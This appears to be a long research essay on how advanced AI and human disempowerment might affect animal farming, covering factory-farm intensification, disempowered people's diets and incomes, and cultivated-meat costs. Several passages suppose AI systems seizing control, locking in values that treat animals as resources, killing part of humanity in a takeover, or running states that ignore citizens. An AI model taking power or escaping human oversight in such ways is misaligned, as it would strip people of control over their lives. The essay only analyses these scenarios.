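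The main objection is that people left alone on Earth wouldn't be fully disempowered. They would have no influence over the AI systems or anything beyond the planet, but they would still run their own farms, markets and governments. They could ban cages, subsidise animal-free products or abolish farming, as people can now. The arguments about taste and identity would also apply to them, because they could act on what they wanted. So the scenario supports a forecast of continued farming mainly for futures in which people still control Earth but nothing beyond it.

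People might have less local power if the AI systems left machines behind to look after them. After a few generations in an AI-run economy, few people might know how to run a hatchery or a feed mill, so the caretaker machines would do it. Whether farms continued would then depend on the machines' goals. If their goal was to leave people's way of life undisturbed, they would probably keep the farms. That is a less arbitrary reason for an AI to preserve farms than the random quirk Jim Buhler had in mind.

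### Animals raised for other uses

Even if everyone stopped eating animals, farms might still raise them for fur, research, pet food and the other uses mentioned earlier. The reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* who listed those uses also named semiconductor materials, and was especially worried about remote-controlled cyborgs, living animals fitted with electronics that steer them.

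Some of these uses depend on meat production. Most leather comes from cattle that farmers raise mainly for beef or milk, and much pet food comes from parts of slaughtered animals that people don't eat. If people stopped eating meat, the makers of these products would have to find substitutes or pay the full cost of raising the animals.

Pet food illustrates how many animals might be farmed. Suppose a cat eats 50 grams of chicken a day, or about 18 kilograms a year. At 2 kilograms of meat per bird, that is nine chickens, so 100 million cats would eat about 900 million chickens a year. Chicken farming would continue, but with roughly 1% as many birds slaughtered as now. If the cats instead ate insects weighing a tenth of a gram each, they would eat about 18 trillion a year, many times more than farms kill now.

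An AI-run economy would keep animals for its own purposes only until machines did their jobs better, as happened with oxen. But insects feed themselves, heal minor injuries and reproduce, and even very capable AI systems might find it hard to build tiny robots that do the same.

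## The view that AI would make animal farming larger and harsher

Farms that survived the arrival of advanced AI might change. Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, is among those who fear that AI will make farming larger and harsher. They start from the limits that farms face today. Crowded animals catch diseases, farms have to pay workers, each worker can look after only so many animals, and anyone who enters a barn may object to what goes on there. AI could weaken all these limits, and competition would reward the farms that took the most advantage of this. If people had also lost power, they couldn't pass laws to stop it.

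### Disease, crowding and breeding

Antibacterial drugs loosened one of these limits in the last century. Until then, farms had kept herds and flocks fairly small because one infection could wipe out the whole group. The drugs prevented infections as well as curing them, and animals that took them grew faster. Bayer advertised one to British livestock farmers in the 1930s, and in 1948 Merck obtained a licence to add another to American poultry feed. Singer and Tse argue that the drugs were a major reason factory farms replaced small ones, and that this harmed animals far more than better health helped them. They expect AI systems that detect disease early to have the same effect. Several AI companies already advertise that their systems let farms fit more animals into the same space.

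Lewis Bollard explained to Patel in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* that a farm makes more money by doubling the number of animals in a barn, even if 10% more of them die. Suppose a barn holds 20,000 chickens and 5% die before slaughter, which leaves 19,000 to sell. With 40,000 chickens and a 15% death rate, the farm would have 34,000 to sell, but 6,000 would have died in the barn instead of 1,000. An AI system that cut the death rate would make the crowded barn even more profitable.

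Bollard himself worries that AI could remove the main remaining constraint, the limit on how far farms can push animals' bodies. For example, a computer model might predict that a heavier breed of chicken would develop heart disease at 30 days old, and the farm could plan to kill the birds at 28 days.

Breeders have already changed farm animals a great deal without AI. Chickens raised for meat grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and many go lame before slaughter. Their parents must live past puberty to breed and would collapse if they ate freely, so farms feed them about 30% of what they would choose to eat.

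### Barns without people

Farms already provide very little individual care. Bollard visited an egg farm where one farmer looked after 200,000 hens, which leaves less than a fifth of a second per bird in a ten-hour day. He found hens caught in the wire of their cages, where they would slowly starve. Sensors could in principle do better, and *Industry 4.0 and Precision Livestock Farming (PLF)* presents them as a way for farms to grow while giving each animal attention. But Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, conclude that claims of better welfare remain largely unproven, because few of the technologies designed for welfare have reached farms.

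Monitoring could also change which kinds of farm succeed, and Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, expect it to help the worst kinds most. Some farms keep meat chickens in cages stacked four high, and workers looking for sick or dead birds have to climb to the top through air thick with ammonia. Automatic monitoring would remove much of that work, but would save less on a free-range farm. Caged birds might then be better off than they are now, while the average farmed bird became worse off because more birds were caged. Suppose life in an open barn scores 5 and life in a cage scores 2, and monitoring raises the cage score to 3. If the share of birds in cages rose from 20% to 80%, the average score would fall from 4.4 to 3.4.

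Machines would also leave fewer people to see how the animals are treated. According to The Gazette, one selling point of a barn robot called Poultry Patrol is that farmers could stay out of the barn for up to two weeks, which protects the birds from infection. In CPIF's *Poultry welfare robot could augment human labor*, a sales director for another robot says the company isn't trying to take anyone out of the chicken house. But an AI-run economy would have no particular reason to send people into barns.

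### Farms run only for profit

In UNCHAINEDTV's *AI & Animals* (2026), Singer says that China and some European countries have begun to let AI run factory farms, and that a system designed only to maximise the owner's profit would be even worse for animals than human managers are. Managers want profit too, but they may also feel pity or shame. A profit-maximising system would avoid a scandal if the scandal cost more than the cruelty saved, but people without power might be unable to cause one. In the same discussion, Constance Li of Sentient Futures says that an AI that simply does what its user tells it could be very bad for animals if the user owns a factory farm.

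Kinder owners would face competition from less kind ones. Bollard gives the example of a 1990s study which found that meat chickens chose feed containing a painkiller, suggesting they were in chronic pain. The industry responded by breeding birds with stronger legs. The birds could then walk to the feed more easily and carry more weight, so breeders made them heavier and undid the improvement. He thinks the industry will always race to the bottom unless governments or large buyers set a minimum standard.

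Cheaper production could make farming larger as well as harsher. *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision* treats the effect on each animal as highly uncertain. If a farm could predict heat stress exactly, it might cool its barns more, or it might get away with cooling them less. The essay treats a rise in the number of animals as more certain, because farms mostly buy precision systems to cut the cost of each animal, and lower costs make it worthwhile to raise more. According to Bollard, the price of chicken halved while the birds' growth rate quadrupled, and consumption tripled. Patel objected that people might have eaten more chicken anyway.

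The number of farmed animals would grow only if people bought more animal products, and disempowered survivors might not have the money to do so. Conditions could get worse without any rise in demand, because a supplier that wanted to feed people as cheaply as possible could crowd the animals even if it needed only a few.

### Rulers with no concern for animals

Animal welfare law already has large gaps. The European Union limits how densely farms can stock animals, but the United States has no federal limit, and China has some of the weakest animal welfare laws in the world, according to Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch. They also describe how a company could claim to monitor its hens for broken bones while setting the detector to flag only the worst cases. Welfare laws usually make a person responsible for the animals, and it is unclear who that would be on a farm run entirely by AI.

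People could stop pressing for better laws long before they lost the formal right to make them. Mass unemployment might leave animal advocates struggling to support their families and the public with little sympathy to spare for animals. Great abundance might have the same result if people spent their days on addictive entertainment, or trusted AI systems so completely that they assumed anything the systems permitted was acceptable. Meat companies could also use AI to make persuasive videos of contented animals. Once fake videos were common, viewers might dismiss real footage from inside a farm.

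A takeover could make such attitudes permanent. An AI system might take control with values it had absorbed from human culture, including the idea that animals are tools, resources or ornaments, and nobody could then change those values. It could keep using animals without hating them. Bollard fears that AI systems that learn from human behaviour will conclude that mass cruelty is acceptable as long as it happens behind closed doors. In Open Philanthropy's newsletter, he doubts that AGI would lock in any values, good or bad, "so long as humans remain in control", but in these futures they no longer are. An AI that saw animals as resources would still need a use for them, most likely feeding people.

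A small human elite might instead use AI to seize power everywhere and set up a permanent world government. Some of the elite might care about animals, but too few to change how farms worked, and surveillance would prevent organised opposition. A few animals would live fairly well as pets of the rich, in ornamental duck ponds or on old-fashioned pastures. The total number of animals would depend mainly on what the elite let everyone else eat, because the rulers' own meals would add little. A million people who each ate 100 kilograms of meat a year, at about 4 kilograms per animal, would account for 25 million animals, compared with 88 billion land animals killed for meat now.

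### New species on farms

AI could also make it profitable to farm animals that people find hard to raise. According to Singer and Tse, fish farmers in China still mostly follow principles from a treatise written more than 2,400 years ago, and many lose a large share of their fish to disease, dirty water and temperature changes. Skilled farmers also struggle to pass on what they know. An AI system could learn from the best farmers and monitor the ponds day and night. Octopuses are harder to farm because they mostly live alone, may eat one another when crowded and have young that rarely survive in tanks. An AI system that monitored each animal constantly might overcome some of these problems.

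Insect farming has come closest to running without people. The British company Better Origin makes a farm called the X1, which Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe as a black shipping container. The owner, who needs no knowledge of insects, tips in food waste. AI controls feeding, growth and killing, and engineers deal with faults remotely.

Farms could feed insects to other animals, which would multiply the number killed. Suppose each meat chicken ate 4 kilograms of feed in its life, and insects weighing a tenth of a gram each made up 5% of that feed. Each chicken would eat 2,000 insects, and 79 billion chickens would eat about 158 trillion, roughly 150 times as many as farms kill now. If insects can suffer, this could matter more than any change in the treatment of chickens.

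### How far animals' bodies can be pushed

Bollard is pessimistic about the near term but somewhat more optimistic about the longer run, because animals' bodies limit how much AI can improve farming but not how much it can improve production from cells. Like Matt Reardon, he doubts that factory farms would spread into space.

Costs could still fall a lot despite this limit. Feed makes up 60–70% of the cost of fattening pigs, according to research cited in *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision*. If the share is 65%, and AI made everything else free and cut the feed each pig needed by a quarter, the cost would fall by about half. That is as much as the price of chicken has fallen since the 1950s.

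Biology would limit efficiency on AI-run farms, as it does on human-run farms. But farms that reached this limit could still become crueler, because they would still compete, and small savings from giving animals less space or care might then decide which farms survived.

### Whether wealth would make farms humane

Others expect economic growth to improve farms. Yaman, in *The Optimist's Barn*, a newsletter on farming and technology, argues that better treatment of animals becomes more affordable as people spend a smaller share of their income on food. One instalment, *Imagining the Chicken Farm of the Future, Part 1*, considers a forecast that AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year, which would make each generation about 1,000 times richer than its parents. People would still want to eat animals, but they could afford to spend far more on the animals' welfare. *AI probably won't make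 factory farms obsolete* similarly suggests that greater wealth might even give farmed animals lives worth living without any change in human values, since many people already care somewhat about animals.

The main difficulty, which that essay concedes, is that people already decline nearly free improvements. If better treatment cost an extra $1 per chicken, it would cost $79 billion a year for all 79 billion chickens, less than a tenth of 1% of the world's economic output. Many changes would cost much less. Farms commonly castrate piglets with a blade and no pain relief, although an injection can do the same job. Bollard also points out that the industry won't pay for air conditioning or fire sprinklers. Tucker-Davis argues that this unwillingness is built into factory farming, whose purpose is to get the most output at the lowest cost.

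Some improvements do spread. Hatcheries can now scan eggs and discard the male ones early in incubation instead of killing male chicks after hatching. About a third of the European egg industry uses this technology, which has spared around 200 million chicks. But it took campaigners to draw attention to the killing, and about $10 million from governments and donors to start the first companies. National wealth alone has not been enough to reduce suffering on farms either. Bollard says that richer countries have overwhelmingly eaten more meat and kept more animals on factory farms. He thinks Germany has probably begun to reduce the total suffering on its farms, but only because skilled advocates turned public concern into rules for shops and farms.

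The argument from wealth depends on someone with power wanting animals to live better. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch imagine a sanctuary that uses cameras, tracking collars and AI to keep its animals healthy, with no need to make money. A factory farm could use much the same equipment, but its animals would live differently because its owners had a different goal. In a world of disempowered survivors, the AI systems or a ruling elite would choose the goal. Even if they were rich enough to give every hen a meadow, they might have no reason to do it.

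Bollard once asked a maker of gestation crates, the narrow metal stalls that confine pregnant pigs, whether it expected to keep selling them in Asia forever. The company, which had already stopped selling them in Europe and the United States, said no. It expected people in Asia to turn against the crates as they grew richer and saw pictures of them on social media. That forecast assumes that farms must respond to public objections.

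## Who would pay for and decide what people without power eat

Farms have to take notice of public objections because the public buys their products and elects the governments that regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. What happened to farmed animals would then depend on who paid for people's food and who chose it, and these might be different parties.

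### How people lose their hold on the economy and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that people mostly produce things for other people. Their example is coffee, but the same applies to chicken. Supermarkets have chicken because farmers, drivers and shop staff earn money by getting it there, and shoppers can buy it because they are paid to work.

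If AI did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers. Employers would have reason to switch, since they could copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. AI systems don't tire, and employers currently owe no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would make firms even more dependent on AI.

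However, wages might rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task, as they do in the paper's simplified model. Demand for meat could follow the same course, so farmers might build barns shortly before their customers lose their incomes.

Governments would go through a similar change. They have historically relied on citizens for taxes, administration and military service, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that treats people badly enough risks a revolt. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems staffed the police and the army, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people.

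The comparison isn't conclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its economy still depends on Norwegians' work.

The paper argues that the obvious remedy, taxing AI firms and sharing out the money, would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government to keep paying them when it no longer relied on their taxes and had less need of them than ever.

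### From wages to food

People who lost their wages could still eat well if they owned shares in AI firms or received a large enough payment from the state. If the state gave cash, people would choose their own food, and farms would go on producing whatever people bought. If it gave food parcels or meals, the government or its AI systems would choose, and a single change to a purchasing contract could alter what millions of people ate.

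Governments already buy food for soldiers, pupils, patients and prisoners. They would buy less for armies if machines replaced soldiers, and they might spend less on schools and school lunches if they no longer needed educated workers. But if the state gave food directly to people without jobs, it could end up buying most of what people ate.

Farm lobbies influence both the subsidies and the contracts. In *Transformative AI and Animals* (2025), animal advocate Kevin Xia considers what would happen to these lobbies in a society where nobody needs to work. According to Xia, the industry's political influence currently rests on the argument that governments must protect farm workers. Automation would undermine that argument by removing the workers. Companies might then present farming as heritage, or use their control of land and data to stay influential.

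Xia assumes a mostly good outcome in which people live on a universal basic income. If AI systems ran the government, an appeal to heritage would work only if those systems cared about human traditions. But a meat company with no human employees would gain as much from a subsidy as one with thousands, and its AI managers could lobby the AI officials who set it.

### Meat eating and income

People generally eat more meat as they grow richer. The world average rose from about 23 kilograms of meat per person in 1961 to 43 kilograms in 2021, with some of the largest increases in South Korea and China, whose economies grew very quickly. FERN, citing a 2023 agricultural outlook, reported that about one in six people live in rich countries and that they eat about a third of the world's meat. That is about two and a half times as much per person as people elsewhere eat.

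Meat consumption per person is growing more slowly. *Meat*, a chapter of the outlook that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes with the FAO, projects a rise of only 0.7 kilograms per person over the coming decade, less than half the previous decade's increase. Consumption would reach nearly 30 kilograms in 2035, counting only edible meat as sold in shops. The figure of about 45 kilograms in this report's accounting identity is for whole carcasses, including bones.

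Researchers disagree about where meat eating peaks:

- The Conversation's *How much meat do we eat?* reports a peak at a national income of around $40,000 per person. Only 6 of the 35 countries studied had reached it.
- *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025), which covers 79 countries over 28 years, puts the peak for meat and for all animal protein at $43,000 to $45,000.
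- A study summarised in Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption And Income* gives a range of $32,000 to $55,000, depending on the statistical method.
- Kmetkova and Scasny (2022) find that animal products' share of the food supply peaks at about $81,500.

The studies disagree partly because few countries are rich enough to show what happens after the peak. In the 79-country study, the turning points lie at the 90th and 95th percentiles of income, and the highest income in the data is about $90,000. If AI made people ten times richer than that, these studies would offer little guidance.

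Whether the peak would apply to people without power also depends on what causes it. In the Kuznets curve study's model, each extra portion of animal food gives less pleasure, and beyond some point also harms health. People who know and care about the harm may cut back once they can afford anything they like. The model allows for a decline but doesn't guarantee one. The study also attributes the decline to concern for the environment and animal welfare, and to better plant-based products.

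OECD's *Agricultural and food markets*, another chapter of the same outlook, attributes recent declines in meat eating in rich countries mainly to price changes rather than changing values, and finds little evidence of a substantial move to plant-based products. If that is correct, rich survivors who could buy cheap meat might not cut back. If the health and welfare explanation is correct, much would depend on what they heard about food from AI-run media.

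The tendency for meat eating to rise with income in poorer countries is a safer guide. A person who wants chicken and has the money will probably buy it whether the money comes from a job or the state. But these studies all compare countries where most people's income depended on somebody's work, and none includes a population living entirely on payments from an AI-run economy.

Poor people also cut back more on animal products when the economy weakens. The OECD modelled a slowdown in economic growth combined with higher energy prices in 2026 and 2027. In the model, consumption of animal products in low-income countries was 1.4% lower in 2027 than it would otherwise have been, and cereal consumption was 1.1% lower. Diets in rich countries barely changed.

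### The Soviet state's meat policy and its collapse

The Soviet Union shows how far a state can raise meat consumption. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, its leaders noticed that their citizens ate less meat than Americans and Europeans, and made catching up a priority. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *The Agricultural Sector Before and After the Breakup of the Soviet Union*, planners kept shop prices stable while real subsidies grew. By 1989, agricultural subsidies equaled 11% of national output. Farms raised so many animals that the country had to import feed, and how much it bought depended largely on its oil and gold earnings. By 1990, Soviet citizens ate at least as much meat as the British on less than half the income.

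The new governments removed most of the subsidies in the reforms of the early 1990s. Prices rose faster than wages, and the USDA estimates that real income per person in Russia fell by about 40% within four or five years. Russians and Ukrainians ate about 40% less meat, milk and other animal products. The table compares Russian herds and flocks in 2000 with the average for 1987–89.

| Animals in Russia | 1987–89 average | 2000 | Change |
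|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 59.9 million | 27.5 million | −54% |
| Pigs | 39.7 million | 18.3 million | −54% |
| Poultry | 639 million | 356 million | −44% |

The number of animals fell by more than consumption because Russia began to import meat. Imports came to supply more than half of its poultry, mostly from the United States, and 20–25% of its beef and pork. If people lost their incomes all over the world, there would be no outside supplier, and production would fall in line with consumption.

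Lower incomes explain only part of the collapse. Kmetkova and Scasny estimate that a 1% rise in income raises the supply of animal foods by at most 0.29%. At that rate, a 40% fall in income would reduce meat eating by only about 14%. The end of the subsidies probably explains much of the difference, because it made meat more expensive just as people became poorer. Farmers were also hurt because the price of feed rose about four times as much as the price they received for meat between 1991 and 1996. Soviet farms tended to exaggerate their output, so the actual fall may have been smaller.

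Meat consumption does not seem to follow political power in any simple way. Soviet citizens had little say over their government but ate a great deal of meat, and Russians ate much less of it in the 1990s, when they had competitive elections. Money and subsidies seem to have affected their diet more than votes did. But the Soviet state needed its people to work and to put up with its rule, which gave it a reason to keep them fed. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, an AI-run state would have no such reason.

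The amount of meat produced is a poor guide to the number of animals killed, as Poland shows. Between 1987–89 and 2000, Poland's beef output fell by 58% and its pork output by 12%, while its poultry output rose by 67%, partly because poultry had become the cheapest meat. Their combined output fell by about 15%. But assuming a steer yields 250 kilograms of meat, a pig 80 and a chicken 2, the number of animals killed rose from about 200 million a year to about 310 million.

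Russian farming recovered as money returned. Meat production rose by 116% between 2000 and 2015, which USDA attributes to renewed subsidies and other helpful policies. People still wanted meat after a decade of poverty. Survivors of an AI transition might likewise still want meat after a long period in which they couldn't afford it, but only a new source of money would revive the farms.

### Rationing

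Britain's government controlled the food supply differently when it rationed meat from 1940 to 1954. Each person could buy meat up to a fixed value, so they could choose between a little of an expensive cut and more of a cheap one. During the war, the government protected dairy herds but let the numbers of pigs and hens fall sharply, because those animals ate grain that could feed people directly.

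Scarcity had opposite effects on chicken farming in wartime Britain and 1990s Poland. British planners wanted fewer hens because they were short of grain, while Polish shoppers on tight budgets bought more chicken because it was cheap. If survivors had a little money and chose their own food, chicken farming might grow even as people ate less meat. If an AI system fed them from limited land, it might close the chicken farms first.

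The British example can't show how an AI provider would behave. British planners needed healthy workers and soldiers, answered to voters and expected the war to end. They also couldn't make protein in tanks at scale. An AI system might be able to, and then it wouldn't need to keep cows.

### Numbers for four kinds of survivor

The accounting identity can turn these diets into rough numbers of animals. The estimates below cover only land animals killed for meat, and they use these assumptions:

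- All the meat comes from farmed animals, and there are no non-food uses.
- The average animal yields 4.1 kilograms of meat, which is the current average across all species. A chicken yields 2 kilograms.
- Well-off people eat 90 kilograms a year, twice the current world average, as people in rich countries do now.
- Poor people eat 27 kilograms, which is 40% below the world average. The reduction copies the fall in Russia.
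- Wards are the 5.2 billion people who would remain if 35% of humanity died in a takeover, as in Redwood Research's guess. They eat 45 kilograms, the current average.
- In the world ruled by an elite, 1% of people eat like the well-off and the other 99% eat like the poor.

| Future | People | Kilograms each | Animals killed per year, current mix of species | Animals killed per year, all chicken |
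|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's diet | 8 billion | 45 | 88 billion | 180 billion |
| Well-off, no influence | 8 billion | 90 | 176 billion | 360 billion |
| Poor, no influence | 8 billion | 27 | 53 billion | 108 billion |
| Wards fed by AI systems | 5.2 billion | 45 | 57 billion | 117 billion |
| Elite and poor majority | 80 million and 7.92 billion | 90 and 27 | 54 billion | 111 billion |

People without influence could still live well on capital or generous transfers, as in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Their share of the economy could shrink enormously without changing their diet. If human spending stayed the same while total output grew a hundredfold, that spending would fall from 70% of output to 0.7%, but it would still buy the same number of chickens, provided land and feed cost no more. Animal farming is most likely to grow in this case.

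The figure of 176 billion assumes that everyone becomes well-off, which may be too optimistic. A government that taxed AI firms would probably pay its own citizens, and most of the firms might be in a few countries. Xia asks whether a single economic system would apply everywhere. If people in today's rich countries kept eating 90 kilograms, while everyone else's consumption fell by 40% from about 36 kilograms, about 64 billion animals would be killed, fewer than now.

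People without power could also lose control of their diet while keeping their money. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more and more purchasing decisions, starting with product recommendations. An AI assistant that did all of someone's shopping could change what they ate without forbidding any food.

**Poor people without influence.** These people struggle to afford necessities, as in absolute disempowerment. If their meat eating followed the weaker link to income in Kmetkova and Scasny, instead of falling as it did in Russia, they would eat about 39 kilograms each and farms would kill about 76 billion animals. If they became much poorer than the Russians did, the number of animals killed could fall close to zero. But if they ate 40% less meat and bought only chicken, farms would kill 108 billion animals a year, which is more than farms kill now (see the table's last column).

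Some poor people might raise animals themselves. Two or three years after the communist governments fell, a typical private farm in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had one cow, two pigs and a small flock of chickens, mostly to feed the household, according to USDA. People would need land to do this, and AI firms that wanted the land for something else could probably outbid them. If everyone in the world lived in households of four, and each household killed two pigs and 30 chickens a year, the total would be 64 billion animals, but few of them would live on factory farms.

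**Wards fed by AI systems.** Here the AI systems pay for everything, so the result depends on how much choice they leave to people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems might respect the choices of weaker minds. Wards who controlled their own fixed share of resources could spend part of it on animals, and the 57 billion in the table would be a reasonable guess if they kept their present diet. Because their share is fixed, though, they would have to give up something else to pay for it.

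If people received only meals, the AI system providing them would decide whether they ate meat, and its decision would depend on its goal. A system that wanted to keep them healthy at the lowest cost would have little reason to include meat, so it might kill no animals. A system that wanted to keep them content might ask what they liked, and farms would continue if they liked meat, even though they had no power to insist on it.

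**A ruling elite and a poor majority.** The elite's meals account for only 1.8 billion of the 54 billion animals in this case, because somebody a thousand times richer than average can't eat a thousand times as much. This may be why Faunalytics reports tentative evidence of a link between greater inequality and lower meat consumption. If the elite kept the best land for itself and gave everyone else a diet of grain and beans, farms would kill only about 2% as many animals as they do now.

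An elite might still supply meat to keep people quiet. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups, such as the army, but an elite with an AI army would have fewer groups to please. If it did hand out meat, it would have a reason to choose the cheapest kind, which would push the total towards the 111 billion in the last column.

### Which assumption changes the result most

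The number of survivors has a fairly small effect on how many animals are killed. Going from 5.2 billion people to 8 billion raises the total by about half. Diet has a larger effect, since the well-off diet contains more than three times as much meat as the poor one.

The choice of species has a far larger effect, since replacing beef with chicken multiplies the number of animals killed more than a hundredfold. If a farmed shrimp yields 10 grams of meat, one more kilogram of shrimp a year for each of 8 billion people would require farms to kill another 800 billion animals annually, about nine times the number of land animals now killed for meat.

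Current trends are towards eating smaller animals. The OECD projects that the world will eat 29 million tonnes more poultry and 6 million tonnes more beef in 2035 than now. At 2 kilograms of meat per chicken and 250 per steer, that would take about 14.5 billion more chickens a year but only 24 million more cattle. Cheaper production could change the mix of animals further.

The choice of species would matter only if the food came from animals. Every figure in the table is based on farmed animals supplying all the meat. If they supplied half, each figure would halve, and if AI made substitutes that people or their providers preferred, each could fall to almost zero.

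## Would animal-free products replace farm animals?

Animal-free products could push the number of farmed animals towards zero only if they are cheap to make and legal, and whoever chooses the food prefers them. Plant-based meat is already much closer in cost to ordinary meat than cultivated meat is. But forecasts about AI mostly concern cultivated meat, because it consists of real animal cells and could in principle be indistinguishable from ordinary meat. It also has more unsolved technical problems than the other substitutes, so Rethink Priorities, a research organisation working on animal welfare among other causes, thinks AI could make more difference to it.

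### How companies grow meat

Cultivated meat starts with a small sample of cells from an animal. Scientists use these to establish a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The cells then go into a steel tank of liquid feed. The tank is called a bioreactor and the feed is called culture medium. Besides nutrients, the medium usually contains growth factors, proteins that signal cells to grow, divide or specialise. Once there are enough cells, the producer may prompt them to become muscle or fat. A steak or a chicken breast also needs a scaffold, an edible structure to which the cells attach. Minced products don't need one, which makes them cheaper.

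Producers used to rely on a medium containing serum from the blood of unborn calves, which slaughterhouses collect when they kill pregnant cows. The serum was expensive, varied from batch to batch, and made the product depend on slaughter. At least six companies now have approval for products made without serum.

### What limits how cheap it can get

The medium accounts for roughly 55–95% of operating costs, according to expert estimates cited by Rethink Priorities. Its cost per kilogram of meat depends on its price and on how many cells each litre yields. At 63 cents a litre, a medium that yields 50 grams of cells per litre costs $12.60 per kilogram of meat, while one that yields 200 grams costs $3.15. A cheaper medium that yields fewer cells may save nothing.

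Cell density determines how much meat each tank produces. A 20,000-litre tank holding 50 grams of cells per litre contains a tonne of meat, and at 200 grams per litre it would contain four tonnes. But crowded cells use up oxygen and release lactate and ammonia, which can poison them. Stirring faster spreads the oxygen but can tear animal cells apart. These problems are harder to solve in larger tanks, so some companies run many small ones, which takes more equipment and space.

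The tanks must also stay sterile. Bacteria grow well in the same warm, nutritious liquid as animal cells, and they divide much faster. Unlike a chicken, a tank has no immune system, so an infection can ruin a whole batch. Some critics expect contamination to get worse as tanks get bigger. Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, reports that several cultivated meat scientists disagreed when asked about this. Sterile equipment also adds to the cost, especially when it meets drug industry standards, as most existing bioreactors were designed to do.

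### Why beef looks easier to undercut than shrimp

Farm animals have a cost floor too, mostly the cost of their feed. The table compares four of them using typical round figures for intensive farms, with feed at 30 cents a kilogram and edible meat at 40% of a steer's weight and 55% of the other animals' weight.

| Animal | Feed per kg of weight gained | Feed per kg of edible meat | Feed cost per kg of meat |
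|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle in feedlots | 7 kg | 17.5 kg | $5.25 |
| Pigs | 3 kg | 5.5 kg | $1.65 |
| Chickens | 1.7 kg | 3.1 kg | $0.93 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 kg | 2.7 kg | $0.81 |

Like animals, cells in a tank burn some of their food to stay alive. If they needed 3 kilograms of crops for each kilogram of meat, about as much as a chicken, the crops would cost 90 cents. Cells can't digest corn or soy, so the producer would also have to refine the crops into sugar and amino acids, and pay for the tanks and for keeping them sterile. These additional costs could reach $4.35 per kilogram before cultivated beef became more expensive than the feed needed to produce a kilogram of beef from a steer. The margin would be 3 cents for chicken, and there would be none for shrimp.

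The comparison favours shrimp farms less than it seems to, because shrimp feed often contains fishmeal and costs more than corn. Shrimp also sells for more than chicken today, so cultivated shrimp might be profitable sooner than cultivated chicken. The most expensive cuts of beef are difficult to cultivate because they need scaffolds. The numbers above matter most in a future where AI has made labour and buildings almost free, leaving feed as the main cost of both farmed and cultivated meat. In that future, chickens are the important case, because they make up most of the land animals that farms kill and convert feed nearly as efficiently as shrimp.

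Even the chicken figure is disputed. The poultry industry sometimes cites a ratio of 3 kilograms of feed to 1 of meat, whereas Friedrich prefers 9 to 1, a comparison of calories from a World Resources Institute analysis. In a comment on *Cultivating hope*, an essay about what to expect from cultivated meat, he explains that feed is only 10–15% water and chicken meat is 65–70% water, so comparing their weights makes chicken look more efficient than it is. If the feed is 12% water and the meat 67%, then 3 kilograms of feed contain 2.64 kilograms of dry matter and a kilogram of chicken contains 0.33, a ratio of 8 to 1. The industry's ratio and Friedrich's can both be right, but a fair comparison has to apply the same correction to cultivated meat, which also contains a lot of water.

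### Costs and sales in 2026

In 2021, the engineer David Humbird made the best-known independent estimate of the cost of cultivated meat, $37 per kilogram if the industry made 100 million kilograms a year. Several companies now claim much lower costs for the growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells. Meatly, a British pet food maker, reports 22 pence a litre and says 1.5 pence is possible at scale. Clever Carnivore, an American company, claims 7 cents a litre. A peer-reviewed analysis funded by the company Believer Meats estimated 63 cents. Companies that need investors have reason to sound optimistic, and Rethink Priorities found no published cost data from a plant working at commercial scale.

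Bioreactors have also become cheaper. Meatly tested a 320-litre bioreactor that cost £12,500, while similar ones can cost £250,000. The Australian company Vow built a 20,000-litre one for less than $1 million. But the industry has hardly any of the capacity it would need. By one estimate, producing just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the entire drug industry, unless cells become more productive.

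Building cultivated meat plants is financially risky. Believer Meats won approval in the United States and built a plant able to make 12 million kilograms a year, but it went bankrupt in December 2025, allegedly still owing its builders $34 million. Matching the world's output of meat from land animals would take about 30,000 plants of that size. Yearly investment in cultivated meat companies fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025.

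Sales of cultivated meat remain tiny. Elliot Swartz of GFI told News From The States that the only cultivated product on sale in the United States was salmon, at four restaurants, and that he did not expect any cultivated product to be sold in supermarkets nationwide within five years. According to a legislative tracker cited in Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*, nobody in the country was producing cultivated meat for sale in April 2026. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* describes a one-day sale at a California grocery in November 2025, where eight meatballs cost $13.99. They were made mostly of plant protein, with fat grown from pig cells.

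### What AI has contributed so far

AI has helped with some laboratory work. Multus, which sells culture medium, uses machine learning to choose recipes from thousands of automated experiments. If a company can run only 100 of 1,000 possible tests, a model can pick the 100 likely to be most informative. Hoxton Farms, a British maker of cultivated fat, has a model that estimates the number of cells in a culture from ordinary images, without dyes that can slow the cells' growth. In 2025 the French company Gourmey announced a digital twin of bird cells, a computer model it can use to test conditions before trying them in a tank.

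Rethink Priorities nevertheless found little evidence, as of April 2026, that AI had caused the fall in cultivated meat costs. Engineers saved money on tanks through their choice of materials and sterilisation methods. No cultivated meat company had published results using AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts protein structures, and none appeared to be using AI to improve flavour. Useful data are scarce because biological experiments are expensive and companies keep their results secret.

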